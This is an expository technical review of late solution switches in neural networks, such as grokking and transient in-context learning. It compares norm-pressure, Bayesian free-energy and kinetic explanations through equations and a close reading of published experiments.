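# Telling apart norm-pressure, Bayesian and kinetic explanations of late solution switches in neural networks

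## Late solution switches and the three explanations offered for them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Further training usually changes little, but some networks switch to a different way of solving the task long after they fit the examples. This change, called a late solution switch, can lead to a generalising solution, which works on new cases, or to a memorising solution, which depends on having stored the training cases. Researchers have offered three kinds of explanation, which are hard to tell apart because they often predict the same curves.

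### Grokking: from memorising to generalising

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the switch towards generalising. The paper describes training a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on part of the table of an arithmetic operation and testing it on the remaining entries. In the best-known run, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input gave no indication that the task was arithmetic. Accuracy on the training entries came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the missing entries barely improved before 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. Power and colleagues called this grokking. It typically occurred when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise. With more data, the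 two accuracy curves stayed closer together.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what changes inside such a network. They trained it on addition modulo 113 (add two numbers, divide by 113, keep the remainder), using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these pairs early, and its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the data. The finished network turned each number into angles on a circle, at five different frequencies, and added the angles instead of looking sums up.

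Nanda and colleagues knew the method the network ended up using, so they could search for traces of it in earlier snapshots. They measured how much worse the network did on its training data when they removed the five frequencies from its outputs, and how well it did when they kept only those frequencies. Memorising took up the first 1,400 passes. The circular method then grew steadily until pass 9,400, while the test loss stayed flat. The test loss fell only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised components disappeared. A slow change in the weights can therefore underlie an abrupt change in behaviour. A report of a switching time, the number of training steps t at which behaviour is equally close to the two solutions, needs to state the threshold used. In this run, a measure of the internals could register the new solution about 8,000 passes before test accuracy did.

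### Transient in-context learning: from generalising to memorising

In-context learning is a network's use of examples in its input to handle a new case, with no change to its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that a network can acquire this ability and later lose it.

The data came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with 20 images of each. Every input consisted of eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one, the query, and the network had to output the query's label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query, and three showed a second character as a distraction. Each of the 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore get the answer either by copying the label of a matching image in the context or by using the association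 between character and label stored in its weights.

Training accuracy cannot show whether the network reads labels from the context or recalls them from its weights, so Singh and colleagues built an evaluator for each strategy. The in-context evaluator randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters in each sequence, so stored labels were useless and guessing was right 50% of the time. The in-weights evaluator kept the training labels but left the query's character out of the context, so only recall could help. Guessing was right 1 time in 1,600.

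In runs of up to 50 million steps, accuracy on the in-context evaluator rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on the in-weights evaluator rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so they showed only the rise. The result is odd because the context always contained the answer, so the network did not need a second solution to get its training cases right. Singh and colleagues conjecture that matching by attention (the operation with which a transformer draws on earlier parts of its input) is always slightly imprecise. That would leave a little loss even after the network had learned the in-context solution, and recall from the weights could remove this residual loss.

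The network also memorises something different here. The addition task repeats the same 3,800 or so pairs, so the number n of distinct training samples is fixed. The Omniglot task allows about 10^27 different sequences, which almost never repeat during training, so the network memorises the labels of characters instead. The relevant fixed quantity is the task diversity K, the number of distinct tasks or item-label pairs in the training distribution.

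Other groups have found the same rise and fall with other data. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found it with random sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports it for a task of classifying random vectors, and Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found it with linear regression, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Recent work still uses the Omniglot task with fixed labels and much the same pair of probes, for example *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which compares transformer designs.

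Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) repeated this experiment in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer network and only two labelled images of context. Accuracy on the in-weights evaluator stayed close to chance. The final solution was a hybrid in which the network recalled the query's label, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the context, even beside the wrong image. The second layer hardly changed during the switch, while the first layer took on a new role. Old and new solutions can therefore share parts, which complicates any explanation that treats them as separate competitors.

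### The basic quantities

The training loss measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples, and the test loss measures the same thing on examples kept out of training. The weight norm is the overall size of the weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, with a strength λ. Under plain gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty, a term proportional to the squared norm that the experimenter adds to the loss. The two are not equivalent under optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, while the 2023 experiments of Singh and colleagues that had a penalty added it to the loss. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of small steps,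 where the weights follow a smooth curve that obeys a differential equation.

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which is the probability of each candidate solution before any data arrive. The likelihood is the probability that a candidate assigns to the observed data. For the usual classification losses, a low training loss means a high likelihood. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate after seeing the data. The ratio of two candidates' posterior probabilities is their posterior odds.

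### The three explanations

The norm-pressure explanation is that a penalty on weight size favours the later solution. Once the training loss is nearly zero, a network can still lower its total loss by producing equally confident outputs from smaller weights. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that grokking happens this way. The generalising solution needs a smaller weight norm to produce the same outputs, so weight decay strengthens it and weakens the memorising one. They predicted, and then observed, that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising after further training on a small enough data set.

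In the Bayesian explanation, the network switches because the later solution comes to have the higher posterior probability. The posterior weighs fit against complexity, and fit counts for more as data accumulate, so a complex solution that fits well eventually overtakes a simple one that fits less well. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, modelled training as updating the odds between a memorising and a generalising predictor. Using three fitted constants and no information about the weights, they reproduced their transformers' outputs almost perfectly. The fit does not explain why gradient descent should behave like Bayesian inference.

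The kinetic explanation holds that the two solutions grow at different speeds, regardless of which has the advantage in the end. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, argue that in a small transformer one part memorises labels while another learns to copy them from the context, and that the two learn largely independently, each slowing the other only by reducing the loss that drives both. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) attributes the delay in grokking to late feature learning. The network first fits the data with its internal features almost unchanged and learns useful ones only afterwards.

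The explanations share ingredients. Varma and colleagues' explanation requires the generalising solution to be slow to learn as well as efficient, and in their simulation grokking vanished when both solutions grew at the same speed. Nguyen and Reddy explain the arrival of in-context learning by speed alone, but they add a penalty on the attention layer's weights to explain its later loss. Experiments will therefore more often test which ingredient sets the switching time, or which one decides the final solution, than compare whole explanations.

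Results on weight decay seem to conflict. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without some form of regularisation. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), on addition modulo 31, none of five runs without weight decay generalised within 15,000 epochs, while every run with a decay of up to 0.003 did. Yet the best-known run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that learned to generalise in modular arithmetic without it, while their weight norm kept growing. Much of the conflict may come from how long the networks were trained. A run that stops at 15,000 epochs cannot show whether the switch would have come later, and *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes that without decay the transition tends to be much later and less sharp. The networks that generalised without weight decay show that grokking in general does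 not require it, but they don't show what sets the timing when decay is present.

### Three grades of observational equivalence

Two explanations are observationally equivalent in a given experiment if they predict the same values for everything it measures. For example, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), follows both from models whose internal features never change and from models that learn new ones. An experimenter can tell these models apart by tracking the features as well as the switching times, but not from the switching times alone.

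The equivalence may be a matter of identical equations, of equations that agree over the measured range, or of agreement on qualitative shape only.

When two explanations have identical equations, they describe the same mathematics in different terms. The standard example is the L2 penalty, which is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior centred on zero weights. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the weights that minimise the penalised loss therefore also have the highest posterior density, and no measurement could decide whether the penalty or the prior is responsible for that minimum. Power and colleagues described weight decay as a prior favouring small weights, but they thought this only partly explained why it helped, because decay towards the network's starting weights helped too.

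Equations that agree over the measured range may differ outside it, where nobody has yet run the experiment. This happens easily in grokking, because the usable range can be narrow. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a sweep of weight decay from 0.001 to 5 on a task with modulus 97, with ten runs at each setting. Every run grokked at settings from 0.1 to 1, none did at 0.01 or below, three did at 2, and none did at 5. Every run therefore grokked only over a tenfold range, in which power laws with slightly different exponents are hard to tell apart. A better design would widen the range or vary something else for which the equations diverge sooner.

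Agreement on qualitative shape is much weaker evidence, because all three explanations can produce a curve with a quick fit, a plateau and a late change. They can also agree on the direction in which a variable shifts that curve. In the 2023 experiments of Singh and colleagues, in-context learning faded more slowly when there were more classes of character. The Bayesian explanation predicts this because a longer list of labels makes a solution more complex, and the kinetic explanation predicts it because a longer list takes longer to learn. Only a quantitative law could separate them. Wurgaft and colleagues offer one, in which the switching time grows faster than linearly with K, but it counts against the kinetic explanation only if the kinetic equations give a different law.

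### Why the direction of the switch matters

In grokking, a network switches from a more complex solution to a simpler one. Both fit the training data almost perfectly, and in the network Nanda and colleagues studied, the sum of squared weights fell as the simpler solution took over. Transient in-context learning goes the other way. The network replaces one general rule with a long list of stored labels, which is a more complex solution, and its training loss drops a little further. An explanation developed for one of these switches may therefore fail for the other.

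The norm-pressure explanation fits grokking, but it fits the Omniglot experiments less well. In those experiments, the switch away from in-context learning happened without any penalty on the norm. A moderate penalty tended to preserve in-context learning, and Singh and colleagues inferred from this that the in-context solution has the lower norm. If so, uniform pressure on the norm would hold the switch back.

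The Bayesian trade-off has the opposite difficulty. As data accumulate, fit counts for more relative to simplicity, so the odds move towards the complex solution. Carroll and colleagues, who use this trade-off to explain the switch they found in regression, acknowledge that it does not cover switches that lower complexity, such as grokking, unless one adds smaller terms that the basic formula omits. The trade-off also depends on new data, but the training pairs in the addition task never change, so their posterior does not change either. A Bayesian account of the delay therefore has to treat training time as a substitute for new data.

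The kinetic explanation can account for switches in either direction, since it needs only a fast solution and a slow one. The difference in speed explains why the later solution is late, but does not by itself explain why the earlier one fades, as the memorised components did in modular addition and in-context learning did on Omniglot. Explaining the fading usually requires adding a penalty or a difference in loss to the kinetic account.

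## Stating the norm-pressure explanation as an equation

Let w stand for all the weights of a network, L(w) for its training loss and V for its squared weight norm. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, training minimises

L(w) + (λ/2)V.

Each step of plain gradient descent then replaces w with

(1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w),

where ∇L(w), the gradient, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The first term shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ, and the second reduces the errors on the training data. Early in training the errors are large and the second term dominates. Once the network fits the data, the gradient is close to zero and most of the remaining movement comes from the shrinking.

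### Drift along the solutions that fit

A network with more weights than training samples can usually fit the data in many ways, and the weight settings that do so form a continuous surface. Shrinking the weights moves them partly off this surface and partly along it. Moving off the surface raises the loss, so the gradient pushes the weights back. The gradient doesn't oppose movement along the surface, so the weights move along it by about −ηλPw per step, where Pw is the component of w tangent to the surface.

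The number of steps t enters only through the product ηλt, so halving either η or λ doubles the time the drift takes. At each step, V falls by 2ηλ times the squared length of Pw. This decrease is at most 2ηλV, and it reaches that limit only if the loss does not counteract the shrinking at all.

In a model with two weights, the training data might fix the first at 1 and leave the second free. If the second starts at 3, it decays as 3 exp(−ηλt), and V falls from 10 towards 1. The training loss stays constant during this decay, but the test loss changes if the model's answers to the test cases depend on the second weight.

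*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* proves the general version for gradient flow as λ approaches zero. Over any fixed time, the weights follow the path they would take without a penalty. Over times of order 1/λ, or 1/(ηλ) steps, they move along the surface in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. A long enough run therefore ends near a point where no small move along the surface would lower the norm further, however small λ is.

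In one of the paper's experiments, a model had to fill in a 20 × 20 table from half of its entries. Three underlying patterns generated the table, but the model could use up to ten. With λ = 0.001, it fitted the visible entries by time 1 but got the hidden ones wrong. Much later, its norm fell and the surplus patterns faded. By time 10,000, three patterns remained and the model had recovered the whole table.

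The theorem requires the unpenalised weights to settle at a finite point. This excludes classification tasks that the network can separate perfectly, such as modular addition with the usual classification loss, because larger weights always lower the loss further. The theorem also concerns only the norm and does not imply that the test loss improves.

### The logarithmic delay

Suppose that the loss does not resist the shrinking. If V equals V₀ when the network has memorised its data, it is V₀ exp(−2ηλt) after t further steps. If the switch happens when V reaches V₁, the delay is

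t = ln(V₀/V₁) / (2ηλ).

With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a fourfold fall takes ln 4 / 0.002, or about 693 steps. A sixteenfold fall takes only twice as long, about 1,386 steps. Halving λ also doubles the delay. The delay therefore depends much less on the norms of the two solutions than on the training settings.

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves a law of this form that does cover classification. When the starting weights are multiplied by a large factor α and the decay is small, the switch comes at about ln α / (ηλ) steps. The formula above gives the same time when V falls by a factor of α².

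The proof also explains why the switch is abrupt. While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction fits the data, so the network keeps its initial features. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so fitting the data requires a larger change in direction. Once decay has removed the factor α, the initial features can no longer fit the data, and the network moves toward a low-norm solution. As α grows, the switch takes up a shrinking fraction of the delay.

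Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, so 1/(ηλ) is five million steps. The network fitted its training data within a million steps, and its test accuracy jumped after roughly ten times as many steps. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump.

The optimiser can change the rate. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) solved the case of momentum for models whose output is linear in the weights. Momentum carries over a fraction β of the previous step into each new one. The free weights shrink at a rate of about ηλ/(1 − β) if the penalty is part of the loss, and at a rate of ηλ if the optimiser applies the decay directly to the weights. With the common setting β = 0.9, the same nominal λ gives delays that differ tenfold, so anyone reporting a switching time needs to state which form of decay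 they used.

Kim checked the first formula on a small network learning addition modulo 17, using one starting point and one data split for all 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, the time to reach it was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a fitted exponent of 1.01. In one run, however, the weights along the free directions shrank several times more slowly than the test loss fell. Kim identified those directions at step 2,000, after the network had fitted its training data (by about step 400) but before its test accuracy passed 50% (at about step 7,000). The network was evidently still changing its features, which the linear theory leaves out.

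### How well the delay law fits

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports the largest test so far, with 293 runs: 258 on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd. The arithmetic runs used a one-layer transformer of width 128 and moduli from 53 to 127, and the parity runs used a small two-layer network. Nearly all runs used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights. The evidence therefore covers only small models on exact algorithmic tasks.

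The law makes the delay proportional to ln(V₀/V₁)/(ηλ). The paper predicts that V shrinks at a rate of ηλ, which was 0.001 in the main runs, and attributes the measured rate of 0.0014 to AdamW. But weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, which multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)², so weight decay alone would shrink V at a rate of about 2ηλ, or 0.002. The measured rate is lower, as expected if the loss gradient offsets part of this shrinking, so there is no need to assume that AdamW speeds it up.

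Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, where every run switched, a straight line in 1/λ fits the switching times well, accounting for 97% of their variance. A stricter check is to multiply each delay by λ and divide it by ln(V₀/V₁). The result should be constant and, with the corrected factor of two, equal to 1/(2η), or 500. The measured averages range from 434 to 625.

The predicted dependence on the learning rate fits the data less well than the reported R² of 0.92 suggests. Cutting η from 0.002 to 0.0001 should have lengthened the switching time twentyfold, but it rose from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of about 120. The paper suggests that the norm at memorisation may depend on η. This is possible, but the logarithm of the norm ratio would have to grow sixfold to explain the difference.

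The paper varied the modulus to examine the effect of the norm ratio. Across 49 runs, the delay correlated at 0.91 with the value calculated from the measured norms. The average delay fell from 2,086 steps at modulus 53 to 585 at modulus 127, as the two norms moved closer together. However, each network trained on half of the table, so the number of samples n also rose, from about 1,400 to about 8,000. More data generally shortens the delay in grokking, so an explanation that doesn't involve norms could predict the same trend.

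Multiplication is a harder test because the task can change while the modulus stays the same. At modulus 97, the average delay was 3,320 steps for multiplication and 950 for addition. The paper attributes the longer delay to the larger norm of the memorising solution. But the logarithm of the norm ratio was about 3.2 for multiplication and 2.6 for addition, so the law predicts a delay only about a fifth longer, while the observed delay was three and a half times as long. Something about the task other than the two norms must affect the timing, and an obvious candidate is how fast the networks learn each operation.

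The paper also used the law to predict the delays of 60 runs from the norm at memorisation and its decline just afterwards. The average error was 35%, and the predicted delays were nearly always too long. The law applies only to networks that memorise. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent never did, because weight decay drove their weights almost to zero first.

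### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

The drift equation does not specify which solution has the lower norm. To address this, Varma and colleagues treat a network as a sum of circuits. Each circuit is an internal mechanism that turns an input into logits, the scores the network uses to compute its answer. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally large logits with a smaller norm.

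In their simplest model, all circuits give the same logits on the training data, and training adjusts only the strength aᵢ of each one. Let Pᵢ be the norm of a circuit at strength 1. In a simple network of κ layers, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a circuit of strength aᵢ has a norm of aᵢ^(1/κ)Pᵢ. Training then minimises

L(Σaᵢ) + (λ/2) Σ(aᵢ^(1/κ)Pᵢ)².

The training loss depends only on the total strength, so moving strength from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one can lower the penalty without changing the loss. This is the same drift as before, with two named solutions on the surface. Varma and colleagues proved that if κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit ends up with all the strength. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some, in proportion to Pᵢ^(−2κ/(2−κ)). In their simulation, κ was 1.2 and the memorising circuit had twice the norm of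 the generalising one, so the final strength ratio was 8 to 1 in favour of the generalising circuit.

λ does not appear in this ratio. Stronger decay should bring the switch forward without changing the final balance between the circuits.

The number of training samples, n, should change that balance. A memorising circuit has to store every new sample, so the norm it needs grows with n, while a generalising circuit already handles new samples and needs no more norm. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and compared them with networks whose logits came almost entirely from the circular method for modular addition. The norm needed for a given logit rose with n in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the others, although it varied considerably with the random starting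 weights.

Below the critical size, weight decay should favour memorising even in a network that has already generalised. Varma and colleagues took networks trained on all 12,769 pairs of addition modulo 113 and continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. Accuracy on the training pairs stayed perfect, but networks trained on the smallest subsets fell to almost zero accuracy on the remaining pairs. Accuracy changed sharply at a certain subset size, which was the same for every strength of decay tested, as the theory predicts. Most of nine further tasks gave the same result. This is the best evidence for the norm-pressure explanation, because few people would have expected the effect without the theory.

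The critical size is less well defined than the theory implies. Networks that started from the generalising solution ended at about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network that started from random weights reached similar accuracy with about 2,000. If the penalised loss alone determined the final solution, the starting point should not matter. Varma and colleagues also found that networks with a random start ended with higher training loss than those with a generalising start. They had presumably stopped at a worse minimum or not finished training, so their final state partly depends on which circuits gradient descent can find, and how fast.

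### What the explanation rules out

If λ is zero, the drift stops and the predicted delay is infinite. Yet some networks grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that this happens because gradient descent has its own bias towards efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of decay. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation much harder to refute unless someone measures that bias separately.

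The explanation also rules out a final solution with a higher norm at equal loss. Gradient descent with small steps never raises the penalised loss, so V can increase by ΔV only if the training loss falls by at least λΔV/2. With λ = 0.0001, a rise of 100 in V requires the loss to fall by at least 0.005. An experimenter can check this using copies of the network saved before and after the switch. The check is strict only for plain gradient descent on the full data set. Adam and AdamW do not lower the penalised loss at every step, so an apparent violation under either is weaker evidence.

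*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* offers a theorem to the same effect, that a delayed switch requires the norm to be lower afterwards than at memorisation. The proof assumes that the gradient of the training loss vanishes once the network has memorised, so it does not cover a switch driven by residual loss. The paper cites its parity runs as support because their norm rose and they showed no delay. But those networks generalised as soon as they fitted the training data, or sooner, so they had no late switch on which to test the theorem.

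### Extending it to a switch towards memorising

The penalised loss does not depend on test performance, so a drift to lower norm can also make a network generalise worse. Lyu and colleagues built an example with a linear classifier in which the effective weight on each input coordinate is the difference of two squares, u² − v². The smallest penalty for an effective weight b is then proportional to |b|, so the drift favours solutions that rely on a few coordinates. When the true rule used 3 coordinates out of 100,000, the classifier first overfitted its 256 samples and later reached 100% test accuracy. When the true rule separated the two classes by a wide gap in a random direction, the classifier generalised perfectly at first. Its test accuracy then dropped to nearly 50%, no better than guessing, while it continued to fit its 32 training samples, which Lyu and colleagues called misgrokking.

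The equation can explain a switch towards memorising if the memorising solution has the lower norm. In transient in-context learning, the network stores K item-label pairs, so K would replace n, and there should be a critical task diversity below which storing the labels needs less norm than reading them from the context. Below this threshold, stronger weight decay would speed up the loss of in-context learning. Varma and colleagues conjectured that the Omniglot experiments were above it. This fits the finding that a moderate penalty protected in-context learning there, but not the finding that in-context learning faded without any penalty, because the equation then contains no drift.

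Alternatively, the memorising solution may have a higher norm and a lower training loss. This switch lowers the penalised loss if the saving in training loss exceeds λΔV/2. But the difference in training loss then drives the switch and the penalty opposes it, so stronger decay should delay or prevent it. This is not a norm-pressure explanation, even if the network trains with weight decay.

A penalty that falls unevenly on the weights could also cause a late switch. Nguyen and Reddy's penalty on the attention layer weakens the in-context solution but not the stored labels, regardless of which solution has the lower total norm. Testing this version of the explanation requires measuring each layer's norm separately and recording which weights the decay applies to.

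## Stating the Bayesian explanation as an equation

The Bayesian explanation measures the cost of a solution by how much room it has in weight space, not by its norm. Let L(w) be the average negative log-likelihood of the n training samples and φ(w) the prior density. The posterior density at w is then proportional to exp(−nL(w))φ(w). A solution corresponds to a region of weight space, because many nearby settings of the weights behave almost identically. Its posterior probability is proportional to the integral over that region,

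Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw.

The free energy of the region is F = −ln Z. A lower free energy means a higher posterior probability, and the log posterior odds of two solutions equal the difference between their free energies.

### From volume to free energy

Let w* be the point in the region with the lowest loss. A point whose loss is higher by δ contributes exp(−nδ) times as much to the integral as w* does. This factor is close to 1 when δ is well below 1/n and close to zero when δ is well above it. So Z is roughly exp(−nL(w*)) times the volume of weights whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum.

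The local learning coefficient (LLC), written Λ, describes how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance falls. For a small tolerance ε, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^Λ. Setting ε = 1/n gives a volume proportional to n^(−Λ), and taking the negative logarithm of Z gives

F ≈ nL(w*) + Λ ln n.

The statistician Sumio Watanabe proved this formula, under technical conditions, as part of singular learning theory, which studies models where many weight settings produce the same function. The terms the formula omits, including the prior's contribution, grow no faster than ln ln n.

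If the loss rises as the square of a single weight's distance from its best value, the weight has to stay within √ε of that value, so the volume is proportional to ε^(1/2) and Λ is 1/2. If the loss rises as the fourth power, Λ is 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to Λ. Λ is therefore roughly half the number of weights that need precise values.

Now suppose that the later solution has a loss lower by ΔL and an LLC higher by ΔΛ. The log posterior odds in its favour are

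nΔL − ΔΛ ln n,

and they cross zero where n / ln n = ΔΛ/ΔL. With a loss gap of 0.01 and an LLC gap of 20, the crossover is where n / ln n = 2,000, which is near n = 19,800. At 10,000 samples the log odds are 100 − 184 = −84, so nearly all the probability is on the simpler solution. At 30,000 they are 300 − 206 = 94. Around the crossover, about 1,000 extra samples take the odds from 100 to 1 against the later solution to 100 to 1 in its favour. A smooth change in the two terms can therefore produce an abrupt switch.

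Doubling the LLC gap, or halving the loss gap, moves the crossover to about 42,600. The omitted terms also affect the crossover. If the prior favours the simpler solution by a further 50 in log odds, the crossover moves from 19,800 to about 25,300. To use measured values in the formula, one also has to express the loss as a log-likelihood, which for squared error means dividing by twice the noise variance. With a noise variance of 0.125, a squared-error gap of 0.01 becomes 0.04, and the crossover in the example drops to about 4,200.

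*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tests the formula on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six numbers into two and reconstructs them. When plotted, its solutions form polygons, with one corner for each number the network represents. Going from five corners to six lowers the squared error from 0.069 to 0.048 and raises Λ from 7 to 8.5, because the six-corner solution fixes three more parameters and each adds a half. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and confirmed that the main transition the formula predicts occurs as n grows.

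Chen and colleagues also trained the same network with stochastic gradient descent. Each sudden drop in the loss came with a jump in the estimated Λ, so training went from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, in the same order as the posterior. They conjecture that a Bayesian transition underlies each of these changes. The shared order is weak evidence for this, because differences in learning speed can produce a similar order. As they note, networks without nonlinearities show a similar progression under gradient descent because they learn the stronger patterns in the data first.

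### Transient ridge regression

Carroll and colleagues applied the free-energy formula to a late switch in a transformer. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs (the context length, C). In each pair, the input x was a list of eight random numbers, and the output y was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. A task was the set of eight coefficients in that sum, which stayed the same throughout a sequence. Carroll and colleagues drew K tasks at random before training, and every training sequence used one of them. The network had to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs.

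There are two ideal ways to do this. A memorising predictor stores the K tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that better fit the pairs so far. No predictor has a lower expected error on the training distribution. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, doesn't use the stored tasks and works just as well on new ones. Both are forms of Bayesian inference about the coefficients. The memorising predictor starts from a prior over the K stored tasks, and ridge regression starts from the Gaussian distribution that originally generated them. This inference takes place within one sequence and is separate from the Bayesian account of training.

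Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps and tested it on new tasks. They used no weight decay, so the slow drift to a lower norm described by the norm-pressure equation was absent. For K from 16 to 128, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorising predictor. It was lowest at step 2,570 for K = 16 and at step 14,700 for K = 128. Carroll and colleagues explain the three main patterns as follows.

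| Task diversity K | Behaviour during training | Expected position of memorising relative to ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | Goes straight to memorising | Much lower loss, lower Λ |
| 16 to 128 | Passes through ridge, then memorises | Lower loss, higher Λ |
| 362 or more | Reaches ridge and stays there | Slightly lower loss, much higher Λ |

The changes between these ranges were gradual. Networks with K = 6 or 8 moved only part of the way towards ridge regression, and those with K = 182 or 256 ended between the two predictors.

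To check the last column, Carroll and colleagues estimated Λ for the finished networks. They let the weights wander randomly around their trained values and measured the average rise in loss, which is larger when more weights must be precise. Among networks that had memorised, the estimate rose with K and passed the value for ridge regression at about the K where the transient behaviour began, as the Bayesian explanation requires.

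Above K = 32, the estimate stopped rising, although a longer list of tasks should be more complex to store. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned only an incomplete version of the memorising predictor, but they do not establish this. For the finished networks at low K, some of the random walks had not settled. This casts some doubt on the rising part of the curve but does not obviously explain the plateau.

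Between K = 32 and K = 128, the point of lowest loss on new tasks moved from step 3,180 to step 14,700. If the plateau means that Λ hardly changed over this range, the Bayesian explanation requires the shrinking loss gap to account for almost all of the delay. That is possible, but the measurements are not precise enough to test it. The value of Λ for ridge regression came from networks trained with large K, so nobody measured both solutions at the same K. The results support the predicted ordering but do not give a crossover.

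Estimates of Λ during training gave mixed support. For some of the smaller values of K in the transient range, Λ rose sharply at about the time the network moved away from ridge regression. For larger values of K, the rise was faint or absent. Λ was already falling in all the networks by then, which may have hidden the rise.

Carroll and colleagues state that gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. They use the formula as an analogy and suppose that some unknown principle gives the loss and Λ similar roles in training. The analogy may fail at large K. If more training counted as more data, networks would eventually switch to memorising at every K, but those with K of 362 or more stayed at ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible explanations, without settling on one: limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to change late in training, and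 a real difference between training and Bayesian inference.

Wurgaft and colleagues doubt that the switch stops at large K. In their regression runs at K = 256 and 512, the network approached both predictors throughout training but approached the memorising one faster. They infer that it would switch with enough training. Their curves are consistent with that inference, but these networks had not switched by the end of training.

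### A hierarchical Bayesian model of training

Carroll and colleagues could predict only the order of events. Wurgaft and colleagues wrote an equation that predicts the network's outputs. After t training steps with K tasks, the log odds of the memorising predictor against the generalising one are

γ t^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 · (S_M^β − S_G^β).

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the other predictor's on training sequences, and S_M and S_G are the lengths in bits of the shortest descriptions of the two predictors. The experimenters fit the constants α, β and γ, which are unrelated to the momentum and initial scale in the norm-pressure equations.

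The evidence term comes from an assumption about how efficiently networks learn. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss exceeds its final value by an amount proportional to t^(−α), where t is training time. Adding up this excess over training gives a total proportional to t^(1−α). They treat this total as the number of samples an ideal Bayesian learner would have needed. If α were 0.5, four times as much training would provide twice as much evidence.

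The other assumption is that networks are biased towards simple solutions, with the prior probability of a predictor proportional to 2^(−S^β), where S estimates the length of the predictor's shortest description. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code for each predictor, together with any stored data, using four standard compression programs, and took the smallest compressed size as S. The memorising predictor has to include all K tasks, so its value, S_M, grows with K.

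The log odds convert into a probability p for the memorising predictor. The model predicts the network's output as p times the memorising prediction plus (1 − p) times the generalising one. Wurgaft and colleagues call the model hierarchical because it weighs two predictors that are themselves Bayesian. Setting the log odds to zero gives a formula for the switching time. The fitted β is smaller for wider networks.

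This equation resembles Watanabe's, but the two come from different theories. In Watanabe's formula, the evidence grows in proportion to n and the complexity term grows with ln n. In the hierarchical model, the evidence grows more slowly than training time and the complexity term is constant. Λ is a property of a particular network's weights, while S is the size of a program that the researchers wrote. A predictor with short code could still be hard for a transformer to implement.

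The derivation is also loose in defining γ as a constant divided by a predictor's average loss. That loss depends on both K and the predictor, but the fit uses a single γ for all values of K. It is safer to treat the equation as a well-motivated guess, supported by its good fit, than as a consequence of the two assumptions.

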